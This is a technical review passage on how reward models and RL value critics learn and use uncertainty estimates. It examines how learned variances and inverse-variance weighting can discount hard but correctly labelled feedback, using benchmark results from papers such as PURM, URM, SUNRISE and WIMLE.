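Part of the dispute is about definitions. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many different quantities. People use "aleatoric" both for randomness in the data and for the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training data. A reward model that never learned to check doses would have a great deal of the second kind of uncertainty about dosage labels, even though the labels aren't random.

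*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty isn't noise, yet no amount of further data of the same kind removes it, while a single observation of another kind does. Similarly, a thousand more single labels leave the dosage and tone answers looking alike, but repeat labels separate them.

The empirical part of the dispute began with *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which tested nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty in image classification. Twelve of them gave separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Within each method, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means they rank the images identically. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues put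 this unavoidable part at 0.45 at most. Most correlations between the methods' estimates and human annotators' disagreement about each image were only 0.37 to 0.46.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation alone proves little. If noisy images really are the ones a model knows least about, two accurate estimates will be correlated. They instead changed one source of uncertainty at a time, by training on between 1% and 100% of the data or by randomly swapping labels.

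Their results were still mostly negative. On a smaller image dataset, the aleatoric estimates rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. Unlearned patterns would have made the estimates fall as data was added. The rise may reflect the overconfidence of networks that have memorised a small dataset. The method closest to a learned variance, which predicts a spread for each class score, also counted label noise as epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble on ImageNet did better. Its epistemic estimate passed both tests, but its aleatoric estimate still changed with the amount of data.

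Ensembles are also limited in how much uncertainty they can detect. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) shows that disagreement among M networks can add at most log M to the measured uncertainty, however unfamiliar the input. It adds nothing if all the networks confidently make the same mistake, so an ensemble of reward models that all take no account of doses would give no warning of a dosing error.

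Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They combined real inputs from 13 datasets with artificial targets so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Most of the 17 methods they tested missed the predictor's bias, meaning its systematic error. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which model a range of plausible functions, came closest to the correct uncertainty.

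*HybridFlow* (2025) reports positive results on three regression datasets, where its two uncertainty estimates had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation in a comparison with the Gaussian likelihood loss and the beta-weighted version. By de Jong and colleagues' argument, though, low correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are right.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence. Its method gives each kind of uncertainty its own parameters and training target. The aleatoric output learns to predict how much annotators disagree, and the epistemic output learns to predict the model's errors. The correlation between the two outputs was about zero, compared with above 0.7 in standard methods, and the aleatoric output tracked the annotators' disagreement. This works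 because several people labelled each input, so the model has information about noise that doesn't come from its own residuals. A reward model with one label per comparison has no annotator disagreement to train on.

### What repeated annotation shows

Repeat labels also show what annotators disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of paired answers: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

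Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In MultiPref, many of the other disagreements were about whether and how to refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. But the labels come from different people, so they don't show how often one person would label the same comparison differently if asked again. Some of what looks like individual preference may therefore be random.

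The errors matter most here. Annotators can easily miss a false statement, or differ over how serious it is. If two annotators catch a dosage error and two miss it, the vote splits just as it would in a disagreement over length, although the two who caught the error are right. Down-weighting every split vote would discount such cases too. On these figures they make up 5% to 6% of all pairs, but the hand-read samples were small. That estimate also leaves out labels that everyone agrees on but the model still can't predict, as in the example of the ten experts.

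Fang and colleagues report that votes are also split on a substantial share of comparisons in newer datasets with several judgements per comparison, including HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Some of those votes come from AI judges, which may disagree for different reasons than people do.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can recognise divisive pairs. They measured how often a model ranks a divisive pair as more divisive than another pair, where guessing would give 50%. Their Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 49%. They also trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, using all the annotators' labels and how strong their preferences were. It scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. Those scores are better than guessing but far from those of a reliable measure of disagreement.

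An earlier mean-and-variance design, which learned only from which answer each annotator chose, did worse than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same annotators' labels. It predicted the preferred answer 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65% and 68% for the Bradley-Terry model. Discounting hard comparisons could explain the lower accuracy. So could the design's other limitations, since it ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the scores and variances.

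## Reward models trained on comparisons

The Gaussian likelihood loss doesn't fit comparisons, because a judge who prefers one answer to another gives no target score, so there is no residual to divide by a variance. A learned scale can still divide the margin between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. This changes the algebra in ways that make it partly easier and partly harder for the model to discount hard feedback.

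### No charge for a large scale

Let m be the margin of a pair and s a positive scale that the model outputs for it. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(m/s), and the loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m/s))

With s fixed at 1, this is the plain Bradley-Terry loss. A larger s moves the prediction towards 50%.

Unlike the Gaussian loss, this one has no logarithm term that grows with the scale. If the model ranks a pair wrongly, m is negative and raising s always lowers the loss. The limit is log 2, or about 0.69, the loss for predicting a coin toss. The pull on the margin shrinks at the same time:

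pull = σ(−m/s) / s

For a pair with a margin of −3, the numbers are:

| Scale | Loss | Pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Raising the scale from 1 to 10 cuts the loss by 72% and the gradient by 94%, but leaves the ranking just as wrong.

Plain Bradley-Terry training gives the largest gradients to misranked pairs, so mislabeled pairs can have a large effect on the model. If an annotator mislabels a pair that the model would otherwise rank correctly by 5 points, the margin becomes −5 and the loss gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. A learned scale can limit the damage from such labels.

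For a single misranked pair, though, every increase in the scale s lowers the loss a little more, so the loss sets no limit on how large s can grow. In the Gaussian loss, by contrast, the variance settles at the squared residual. Raising the scale may also lower the loss faster than correcting the margin m. If the network outputs log s, the gradient for that output is |m| times the gradient for the margin, so at a margin of −3 the loss is three times as steep in log s as in the margin. If both outputs are equally easy to change, training on a badly misranked pair at first does more to raise its scale than to correct its ranking.

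### How correctly ranked pairs limit the scale

The model computes the scale s from the prompt and the answers, without the label, so it can't raise s only on the pairs it ranks wrongly unless it has memorised them. Pairs with similar representations get roughly the same scale, and raising it increases the loss on those ranked correctly. At a margin of 3, raising s from 1 to 10 increases the loss from 0.05 to 0.55.

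Suppose every margin in a cluster of similar pairs has size 1 and the model ranks a share p of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when σ(1/s) equals p, which gives

s = 1 / log(p / (1 − p))

In the medical example, suppose each comparison is between an answer with the right dose and one with the wrong dose. The experts always prefer the right dose, but the model ranks only 55% of the pairs correctly. The scale that minimizes the average loss is then about 5. Raising the scale from 1 to 5 lowers the average loss from 0.76 to 0.69 and the pull of each misranked pair from 0.73 to 0.11, but it doesn't correct any of the rankings.

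The same formula gives the best scale at other levels of accuracy, with margins still of size 1:

| Share ranked correctly | Best scale | Pull of a misranked pair | Average pull per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 1.98 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.22 | 4.55 | 0.09 |

A misranked pair in the 90% cluster influences training 18 times as strongly as one in the 55% cluster. Both would have equal influence if the scale were fixed.

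More reassuringly, the last column shows that a cluster's average pull peaks when the model ranks about 80% of its pairs correctly, then declines because few errors remain to correct. In the Gaussian loss, by contrast, the pull of a well-fitted example keeps growing as its residual shrinks. The loop that Seitzer and colleagues describe should therefore be weaker in comparison models, since easy pairs stop dominating once the model has learned them.

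At an accuracy of 50% or less, no finite scale is best, so nothing limits the scale's growth. A model could fall below 50% on a cluster if it has learned to favour fluent answers and the fluent answers there tend to contain the dosage errors. Plain Bradley-Terry training gives these pairs the largest gradients. With a learned scale, the outcome depends on whether the model corrects the margins before the scale grows too large.

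A plain Bradley-Terry model can also lower its loss without learning, by shrinking the margins in the 55% cluster from 1 to 0.2. This gives the same predicted probabilities as a scale of 5, but the model can recover from it more easily. For a misranked pair, the gradient on the margin has magnitude 0.55, and the margin needs to move by only 0.2 to reach zero. With the learned scale, the gradient is 0.11 and the distance is 1, so the same correction takes about 25 times as long if the scale stays at 5.

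### Reward distributions and the PURM experiments

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this type, called PURM. For each answer, PURM outputs a mean score and the logarithm of a standard deviation, so the score follows a bell curve instead of being a single number. The difference between two scores also follows a bell curve, whose variance V is the sum of the two scores' variances. PURM's predicted probability is the average of σ(difference) over that curve.

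No simple formula gives this average exactly, so Sun and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. A standard approximation is σ(m/s), where m is the difference between the means and s = √(1 + πV/8). PURM's effective scale therefore equals 1 when V is 0 and increases with V. A scale of 5 requires a standard deviation of about 5.5 for each answer.

Sun and colleagues point out that training lowers the variance of correctly ranked pairs and raises the variance of misranked ones. They approve of this because it matches human intuition about uncertainty, and write that the model should increase its variance on errors "to mitigate the impact of prediction errors". This is the second premise in a comparison model, that the variance depends on the error, whatever caused it.

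To test PURM on noisy data, Sun and colleagues reversed the labels of a random share of training pairs across the whole dataset. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Two ensemble methods did not follow this pattern. The result supports the claim that PURM's uncertainty responds to noisy labels. But because the reversals were random, the test did not show whether PURM's uncertainty can identify which pairs are noisy. It also did not include any pairs that were hard but correct.

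The test also defines uncertainty as the average overlap between an answer's bell curve and those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than as the learned standard deviation. Two curves with means 1 apart and standard deviations of 0.5 have an overlap of 0.61. Doubling both standard deviations raises it to 0.88, and so does halving the distance between the means. The reversed labels may therefore have pushed the mean scores together, as they would in a plain Bradley-Terry model, without much change in the learned spread.

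PURM did slightly better than a plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a standard test in which reward models pick the better of two answers. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Category | Bradley-Terry | PURM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Chat Hard | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| Safety | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Reasoning | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Overall | 82.9% | 84.2% |

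Nothing in these scores suggests that the learned variance did harm overall. An average of five Bradley-Terry models did slightly better still, at 84.8%, but took five times the computation.

Chat Hard matters most here because it contains pairs in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one. Both models did about as well as guessing. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) lists 456 comparisons in this category, so PURM's gain amounts to six or seven pairs. PURM's average loss on Chat Hard was 1.02, while predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.69. So PURM was often confidently wrong, at least judging by its mean scores. Sun and colleagues say the RewardBench results don't involve the uncertainty estimate, so the loss may leave out the learned variance.

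They then used the reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An AI judge compared the policy's answers with those of GPT-4o. With the plain reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then declined. With PURM it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps.

This gain came from subtracting ten times the overlap measure from each score during policy training, which steered the policy away from answers with uncertain PURM scores. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the plain model. With five times the penalty, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the overlap also gave worse results. The experiment therefore supports using an uncertainty penalty, but it doesn't suggest that learning a variance made the mean scores better or worse.

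### Why comparisons cannot fix the scale

A learned standard deviation has another weakness in this setting. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. They use a close relative of PURM that replaces σ with the cumulative bell curve Φ:

probability = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, the fraction stays the same, and so does every prediction. A standard deviation of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own. A plain Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because the noise in its formula has a fixed size.

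Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the relative weights of different examples unchanged. But the same argument applies to each prompt separately, since judges normally compare answers to the same prompt. The model could multiply the means and standard deviations for one dosage question by 10, leave all other questions alone, and make the same predictions. Those comparisons would then have a tenth of their previous influence on the mean scores. The data therefore don't fully determine each comparison's weight, which may also depend on the network's starting point, its regularisation and the order of training.

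This ambiguity affects PURM less because the σ in its formula has a fixed width. But when PURM's variances are large compared with that width, nearly the same ambiguity returns.

Fang and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding two labels to each answer, which they call anchors. One records whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one, which sorts answers roughly into bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and answers of a certain kind exceed them with probabilities of 84% and 16%. On a standard bell curve, these probabilities correspond to 1 and −1. The standard deviation is the distance between the thresholds divided by the distance between these two values, so it is 2/2 = 1, and the mean is 0. If the probabilities were 69% and 31%, the values would be 0.5 and −0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and the same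 mean.

In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the two-anchor model recovered both, while the model trained on comparisons alone did not. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on real datasets, starting from a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table gives their accuracy on two preference benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. In the two-anchor row, the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the anchors.

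| Model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, two anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models, which shows that a reward model can learn a variance without losing much average accuracy. But the earlier mean-and-variance design fell far behind its Bradley-Terry counterpart on MultiPref. The Gaussian model learned from the share of annotators who preferred each answer, while the earlier one learned from each annotator's choice separately. This difference alone probably doesn't explain the different results.

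The anchors raised RewardBench accuracy by 5 to 7 points over the Gaussian model without them. On PPE-P the gains were about 1 point or less, and on MultiPref the plain Bradley-Terry model remained ahead. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fixing the scale, because the anchors also add information about quality from a strong outside model, which none of the baselines received.

The reward models differed more when used to train a policy. When Fang and colleagues used them only to choose the best of several answers, the Gaussian model did about as well as the Bradley-Terry models. Under PPO, answer quality, as scored by a larger reward model, soon declined with the Gaussian model. It also declined with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, so this failure doesn't require a learned variance. The two-anchor models stayed stable. In the Gaussian model without anchors,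 means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which is consistent with the data not determining their scale, and anchors weakened that correlation. The undetermined scale may therefore have contributed to the decline, but the extra information in the anchors could explain the difference between the models with and without anchors just as well.

Anchors fix the units of the spread, but they don't show whether a large spread comes from noise or from what the model hasn't learned. Suppose a judge rates half the dosage answers as good and half as bad, and the model can't tell the good ones from the bad. It then estimates a probability of 50% for both thresholds. The distance between the two corresponding values is zero, so the best standard deviation is infinite. The model would therefore treat the whole group as pure noise, even though the judge was right about every answer.

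### Learning from ratings

Lou and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by training on ratings. For each answer, their model, URM, predicts a mean and a variance for annotators' ratings on each of several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The ratings supply target scores, so the Gaussian likelihood loss applies again, with its inverse-variance weighting.

The experiment compared a plain output layer with two versions that learn a variance. Training started from two existing reward models and ran for one pass over the HelpSteer2 ratings. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

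| Output layer | Starting from Skywork | Starting from Fsfairx |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Plain | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 88.3 ± 0.3 |
| Variance, likelihood loss | 91.7 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.4 |
| Variance, sampled squared error | 92.9 ± 0.1 | 89.9 ± 0.2 |

This is close to a direct test of the Gaussian likelihood loss in a language-model reward model. The loss lowered the score by 0.3 and 0.7 points compared with the plain layer. Both drops are in the direction expected from discounting, but they are about as large as the reported variation. Lou and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer2 is too clean to reveal the likelihood version's advantages, and they expect it to do better on noisier data.

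The third version also outputs a variance, but it can't use it to discount hard feedback. It draws a random score from the predicted bell curve and takes the squared error between that score and the rating. On average, this error is the squared residual plus the variance, so training lowers the variance for every input, and the variance doesn't affect how strongly each rating shifts the mean. Lou and colleagues saw the learned log-scale output become very small and concluded that this version is worse at measuring randomness in preferences. The absence of discounting may partly explain its higher score. They attribute the score to the random sampling, which they think makes the model more robust. Another possible reason is that they averaged the weights of two trained models for this version but not for the likelihood version.

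To check the learned variance, they gave the likelihood-trained model multiplication problems with answers, such as 233 × 6124 = 1,426,892, because language models were known to be poor at arithmetic. The predicted variances were much larger than for ordinary examples from the training data. But multiplication has no randomness, and the three answers they print are all correct. The variance output, which they intended to capture randomness in human preferences, was high because the model couldn't check the arithmetic.

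These problems were test inputs, so the model never down-weighted them. If they had been in the training data with such variances, their ratings would have influenced training less than ordinary ones. Lou and colleagues also found that the model ranked answers more accurately after they removed those with high uncertainty. The variance is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show why the removed answers were difficult.

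No published study appears to have measured how many of the comparisons a reward model down-weights in training are hard but correctly labeled. Sun and colleagues added random noise, Fang and colleagues studied split votes, and Lou and colleagues looked at unfamiliar inputs after training. None of them tracked the weights of individual training pairs and then had experts check the labels. For reward models, the fourth premise therefore rests on the algebra and on indirect cases such as the multiplication problems.

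### Uncertainty outside the loss

A developer can estimate a reward model's uncertainty without letting it affect the training weights. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four such methods. Two are ensembles. The third switches off random units in one network and measures how much its scores change. The fourth calculates how precisely the training data determine the parameters of the last layer.

All four train on a version of the ordinary comparison loss, and none divides the margin by a learned scale. The first premise therefore doesn't hold for them, because a misranked pair keeps its full effect on training however uncertain the model is. An ensemble can still fail to learn about doses, but not because its uncertainty estimate weakened the feedback.

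No method was consistently best. Results depended more on the base model's size and on whether it had already been trained as a reward model than on the choice of method. *RewardUQ* lists models with a learned mean and variance as a separate family but leaves them out of the experiments, so it doesn't show how they compare with the methods it tested.

It does give a theoretical reason to do without a learned variance. The Bradley-Terry formula already includes randomness in the label, since two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. On this view, the only remaining uncertainty is about the scores, and more data would reduce it. Adding noise to the scores flattens the curve that turns margins into probabilities, and with enough noise every prediction approaches 50%. A developer may still want a variance to show where annotators disagree, as Fang and colleagues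 do, but the variance doesn't have to control the training weights to do this.

### When the scale belongs to the annotator

The scale can also depend on the person who made the judgement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the margin m by a factor k, which the model learns from the annotator's characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(k·m), so k corresponds to 1/s. The larger k is, the more reliably the annotator picks the answer with the higher score, and at k = 0 their choices are unrelated to the scores.

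The factor can also be negative. Liu and colleagues interpret a factor of zero or below as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". The pull on the margin is k·σ(−k·m), so it has the same sign as k. At k = 0, the label has no effect on the scores. At k = −1, training lowers the score of the answer the annotator prefers instead of raising it.

This is the right treatment for someone who deliberately gives false labels, but it would be harmful if applied to a minority of experts. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators miss dosage errors and prefer the more fluent answer, which is usually the wrong one, while 10 pharmacists prefer the correct dose. The scores will mostly follow the majority. If the pharmacists labelled mainly such pairs, their choices would tend to contradict the scores, and a negative k would lower the loss. Their correct labels would then push the scores further towards the wrong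 doses. Each person has one k for all prompts, so the risk is smaller if the pharmacists also labelled many ordinary pairs on which they agree with everyone else.

Annotator scales are also ambiguous, because doubling every k and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. Liu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing one part of the formula for k in advance. Their guarantee that training finds the true values also assumes that training starts close enough to those values and, in effect, that the annotators and answers vary enough.

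Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants aged 55 to 64 had a k 0.28 higher than the baseline group's, other things being equal. Participants who were unsure whether they had directly used language models had a k 0.08 lower. Liu and colleagues describe these as differences in rationality. But k measures how well a group's choices agree with one shared set of scores, so a group with different but equally consistent tastes would also get a low k. The published coefficients are differences from a baseline, so they don't show whether k was negative for anyone.

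Their tests on language models also don't show whether the annotator scales improved the scores, because both methods tested used the same reward model with the same learned scales. One method chose among answers by their estimated scores, and the other by the lower ends of the scores' confidence intervals. The second usually did better.

### One weight per objective

The coarsest version learns a single variance for a whole training objective. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2018) proposes this for image networks that learn several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and labelling objects. The tasks' errors often have different units, and balancing them by hand is slow, so the network learns a variance for each task that sets the balance automatically.

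A reward model that predicts several ratings can use the same method. For squared errors, each objective's variance settles at its mean squared error, and its weight is one over that variance. If the mean squared error is 0.25 for clarity and 4 for dosage accuracy, the weights are 4 and 0.25, so a given squared error in dosage accuracy counts for a sixteenth as much as the same error in clarity. If the mean squared error for clarity then falls to 0.01 while the one for dosage accuracy stays the same, the ratio of the weights becomes 400 to 1. This can nearly remove a whole objective from training, including all its easy examples.

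A low weight sometimes reflects only the scale of the ratings. If annotators rate clarity from 0 to 4 and dosage accuracy from 0 to 100, a mean squared error of 4 may be excellent for dosage accuracy. The developer can check by comparing the error with the variance of the ratings. If the dosage ratings have a variance of 4, the model does no better than predicting their average every time. If their variance is 400, the model explains 99% of the variation.

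This check is much easier than finding discounted examples one by one, because each objective has one learned weight, which the developer can monitor throughout training. A single weight also can't distinguish hard examples from easy ones within an objective, so it doesn't change their relative influence on training. But the check works only if the developer has defined dosage accuracy as a separate objective. If annotators give only an overall rating or preference, dosage errors are part of a broader objective, and the weight for that objective won't show whether the model has learned to recognise them.

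## Value models that weight their own training targets

Unlike the reward models discussed so far, which learned from judgements that someone else supplied, many value models learn partly from their own output, because the training target for one state includes the model's prediction for the next. These targets can be badly wrong, especially early in training, so researchers have tried giving less weight to the less certain ones. Most of the experiments use simulated robots and simple games.

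### How an error moves backwards

A state is the situation at one point in a task. For a language model, it is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The simplest target for a state is

target = reward + γ × predicted value of the next state

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Using a prediction inside a target is known as bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from every step without waiting for the end of the task, but any error in the next state's prediction enters the target.

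Suppose a task runs through states A, B and C, and the only reward is −10 on leaving C. With γ = 1, the correct value of all three states is −10. The critic starts by predicting 0 everywhere. C's target is −10 from the start, but B's target is whatever the critic predicts for C. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, the prediction for C reaches −6.5 after ten updates. If C's examples have a tenth of the weight, the prediction reaches only −0.96, so B's target is still almost as wrong as it was initially.

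In that case, B's prediction and target are both close to 0, so its residual is small. A variance learned from residuals would be low at B, making B look reliable even though its prediction is off by nearly 10. Down-weighting C therefore causes an error at B that can't be detected from B's residuals.

The critic can instead wait until the episode ends and train on the return the policy actually obtained, called the Monte Carlo return. This target contains no predictions, but it usually varies more because it includes the chance events of every later step. A parameter λ mixes the two targets, from only the one-step target above at λ = 0 to only the full return at λ = 1.

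### Where the weights come from

In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, Mai and colleagues (2022) treat bootstrapped targets as noisy labels. Inverse-variance reinforcement learning (IV-RL), their method, uses an ensemble of critics, each with a variance output. The variance of a target combines the critics' disagreement with the variances they predict. IV-RL adds a constant to this variance and weights each example in a batch by the inverse of the sum. It also adds the Gaussian likelihood loss to train the variance outputs, so a critic can lower part of its loss by raising its own variance, as in the earlier sections. Mai and colleagues report faster learning on several control tasks, but they warn that training ignores a sample if its variance estimate is too high.

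Adding a constant to every variance keeps a few low-variance examples from dominating the batch. IV-RL chooses the constant to maintain a minimum effective batch size, where effective batch size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In a batch of 32 where one variance is 0.01 and the rest are 1, plain inverse-variance weights give an effective size of 1.7. Adding a constant of 1 raises it to 31. But a batch with 31 equal weights and one weight of zero also has an effective size of 31, so a minimum effective batch size doesn't by itself keep a small group of hard examples from getting little or no weight.

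*SUNRISE* (Lee, Laskin and colleagues, 2020) weights each training example using only the disagreement between critics. It trains five critics and measures the standard deviation of their predictions for the next state and action. As the disagreement grows, the example's weight falls from 1 towards 0.5, a minimum that Lee and colleagues chose because it kept training stable. No example can count more than twice as much as another. The disagreement isn't a learned output, so training can't raise it to reduce the loss. If all five critics make the same mistake, the example keeps its full weight despite the error in its target.

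SUNRISE raised the average score on a simulated hopping robot from 1,781 to 2,643, but hardly changed the score on a running one (4,474 to 4,502). Those figures also include the benefits of the ensemble and of a bonus for exploring uncertain actions. To isolate the effect of the weights, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the rewards and trained with and without weighting. The weighted version learned faster and ended with higher scores. On one humanoid task with much stronger noise, it also beat a version with random weights between 0.5 and 1, so smaller updates alone don't explain the benefit. As in the PURM tests, the added noise carried no information, so the results don't show what happens to rewards that are correct but hard to predict.

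*Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) presents deep variance weighting, which learns the variance with a separate network. The underlying theory concerns the randomness of the next state. An action always leads to the same place in some states, but may lead to places with very different values in others. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, for critics that are linear in known features, weighting by this variance needs close to the least data possible. At γ = 0.99, their bound on the data needed is about 100 times smaller than an earlier method's, ignoring logarithmic factors.

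In the theoretical version, a simulator draws two independent next states for the same state and action. Half the squared difference between their values is, on average, the variance of the next state's value. As with two experts' labels for one answer, this works even when the critic fits its current target badly. But the estimates had to be accurate, and in tests on 300 random problems, 5,000 pairs of draws per estimate were too few to match the results obtained with the true variances.

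The practical version has only one next state per example, so it falls back on residuals. The variance network learns to predict the squared gap between an older target and the prediction of a critic trained on such targets. Kitamura and colleagues expect that critic to fit the older targets well, in which case the squared gap reflects only randomness. Wherever the critic hasn't fitted them, its own error enters the estimate too. The weight is

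weight = the larger of η / (variance + upper constant) and a fixed minimum

The upper constant stops a variance near zero from producing an enormous weight, and the minimum stops any example from being ignored. Training adjusts η to keep the average weight near 1, so reducing the weight of some examples increases the weight of others. Without this normalisation, high variances across all examples would slow all learning.

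In small grid worlds where Kitamura and colleagues could calculate the true variances, the learned weights did about as well as weights based on those variances and better than equal weights. The training data covered every state and action evenly, so no state was rare. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, deep variance weighting improved two standard algorithms in almost every game. The scores are averages, which could hide a few neglected states.

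Min, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Variance-Aware Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, show another way to keep misfit out of the variance. One regression predicts the next state's value, and another predicts the square of that value. The second prediction minus the square of the first estimates the variance. In their analysis, these two regressions use a different half of the data from the main regression. They also keep the variance used for weighting at 2 or above, in a setting where each reward is at most 1. The method relies on features in which the correct values are linear, which a critic that learns its own features isn't guaranteed to have.

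The most recent of these methods, *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026), takes its weights from world models, which are networks that predict what the environment will do next. It trains seven of them and uses them to generate synthetic experience for the critic and policy. For each synthetic step, it draws several predictions from every model and calculates their overall standard deviation σ. The step gets a weight of 1/(σ + 1), while real experience always has a weight of 1. WIMLE therefore doesn't discount any feedback from the real environment, although real steps may be only part of each batch.

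WIMLE solved 8 of 14 tasks on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, compared with 5 for the best competing method. On a humanoid running task, Aghabozorgi and colleagues also trained a version with every weight fixed at 1. It learned more slowly than the weighted version, and early on it sometimes did worse than a version with no synthetic data. With weighting, lengthening the synthetic sequences from one step to six still brought gains. Performance held up at eight steps, even though errors usually accumulate over long sequences and do serious harm.

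### What the two lemmas cover

Aghabozorgi and colleagues support their weights with two lemmas. The first is that with any positive weights, the ideal prediction for each state and action is still the average target. As in ordinary regression, this helps only if the critic can set each prediction freely. The lemma also takes the next state's predicted value as given, so if that value is wrong, the ideal prediction is an average of wrong targets.

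The weight must also be the same for every outcome of a given state and action, but SUNRISE's weight depends on which next state occurred. Suppose an action leads half the time to a familiar state worth 0, with a weight of 1, and half the time to an unfamiliar one worth −10, with a weight of 0.5. The correct average is −5, but the weighted loss is lowest at −3.3, so even a critic with a separate entry for every state would learn the wrong value.

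The lemma can also fail for WIMLE, which may benefit as a result. Where real and synthetic steps cover the same state and action, the weights move the ideal prediction towards the real data. If the real targets average −1 and an equal number of synthetic ones average 0, equal weights of 1 give −0.5, and lowering the synthetic weight to 0.1 gives about −0.91. Correcting the world model's bias is one of the main reasons for using the weights, and they couldn't do it without this shift.

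The second lemma applies the theorem on inverse-variance weighting to linear critics, for which weights of 1/σ² are the most efficient whether the variance comes from randomness or from ignorance. But the theorem's conditions can fail here. A world model that consistently gets a movement wrong produces errors that don't average to zero. Two targets that use the same next-state prediction share its error, so they aren't independent. The linear features must also be able to represent the correct values, and the next example shows why this requirement matters.

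WIMLE's results don't test the second lemma directly, because its critics are deep networks and its weights aren't inverse variances. Increasing σ from 1 to 10 cuts WIMLE's weight by a factor of 5.5, while inverse-variance weighting would cut it by a factor of 100.

### A rare loss

Discounting noisy targets can harm value estimation even when the model has not mistaken difficulty for noise and its variance estimate is exactly right.

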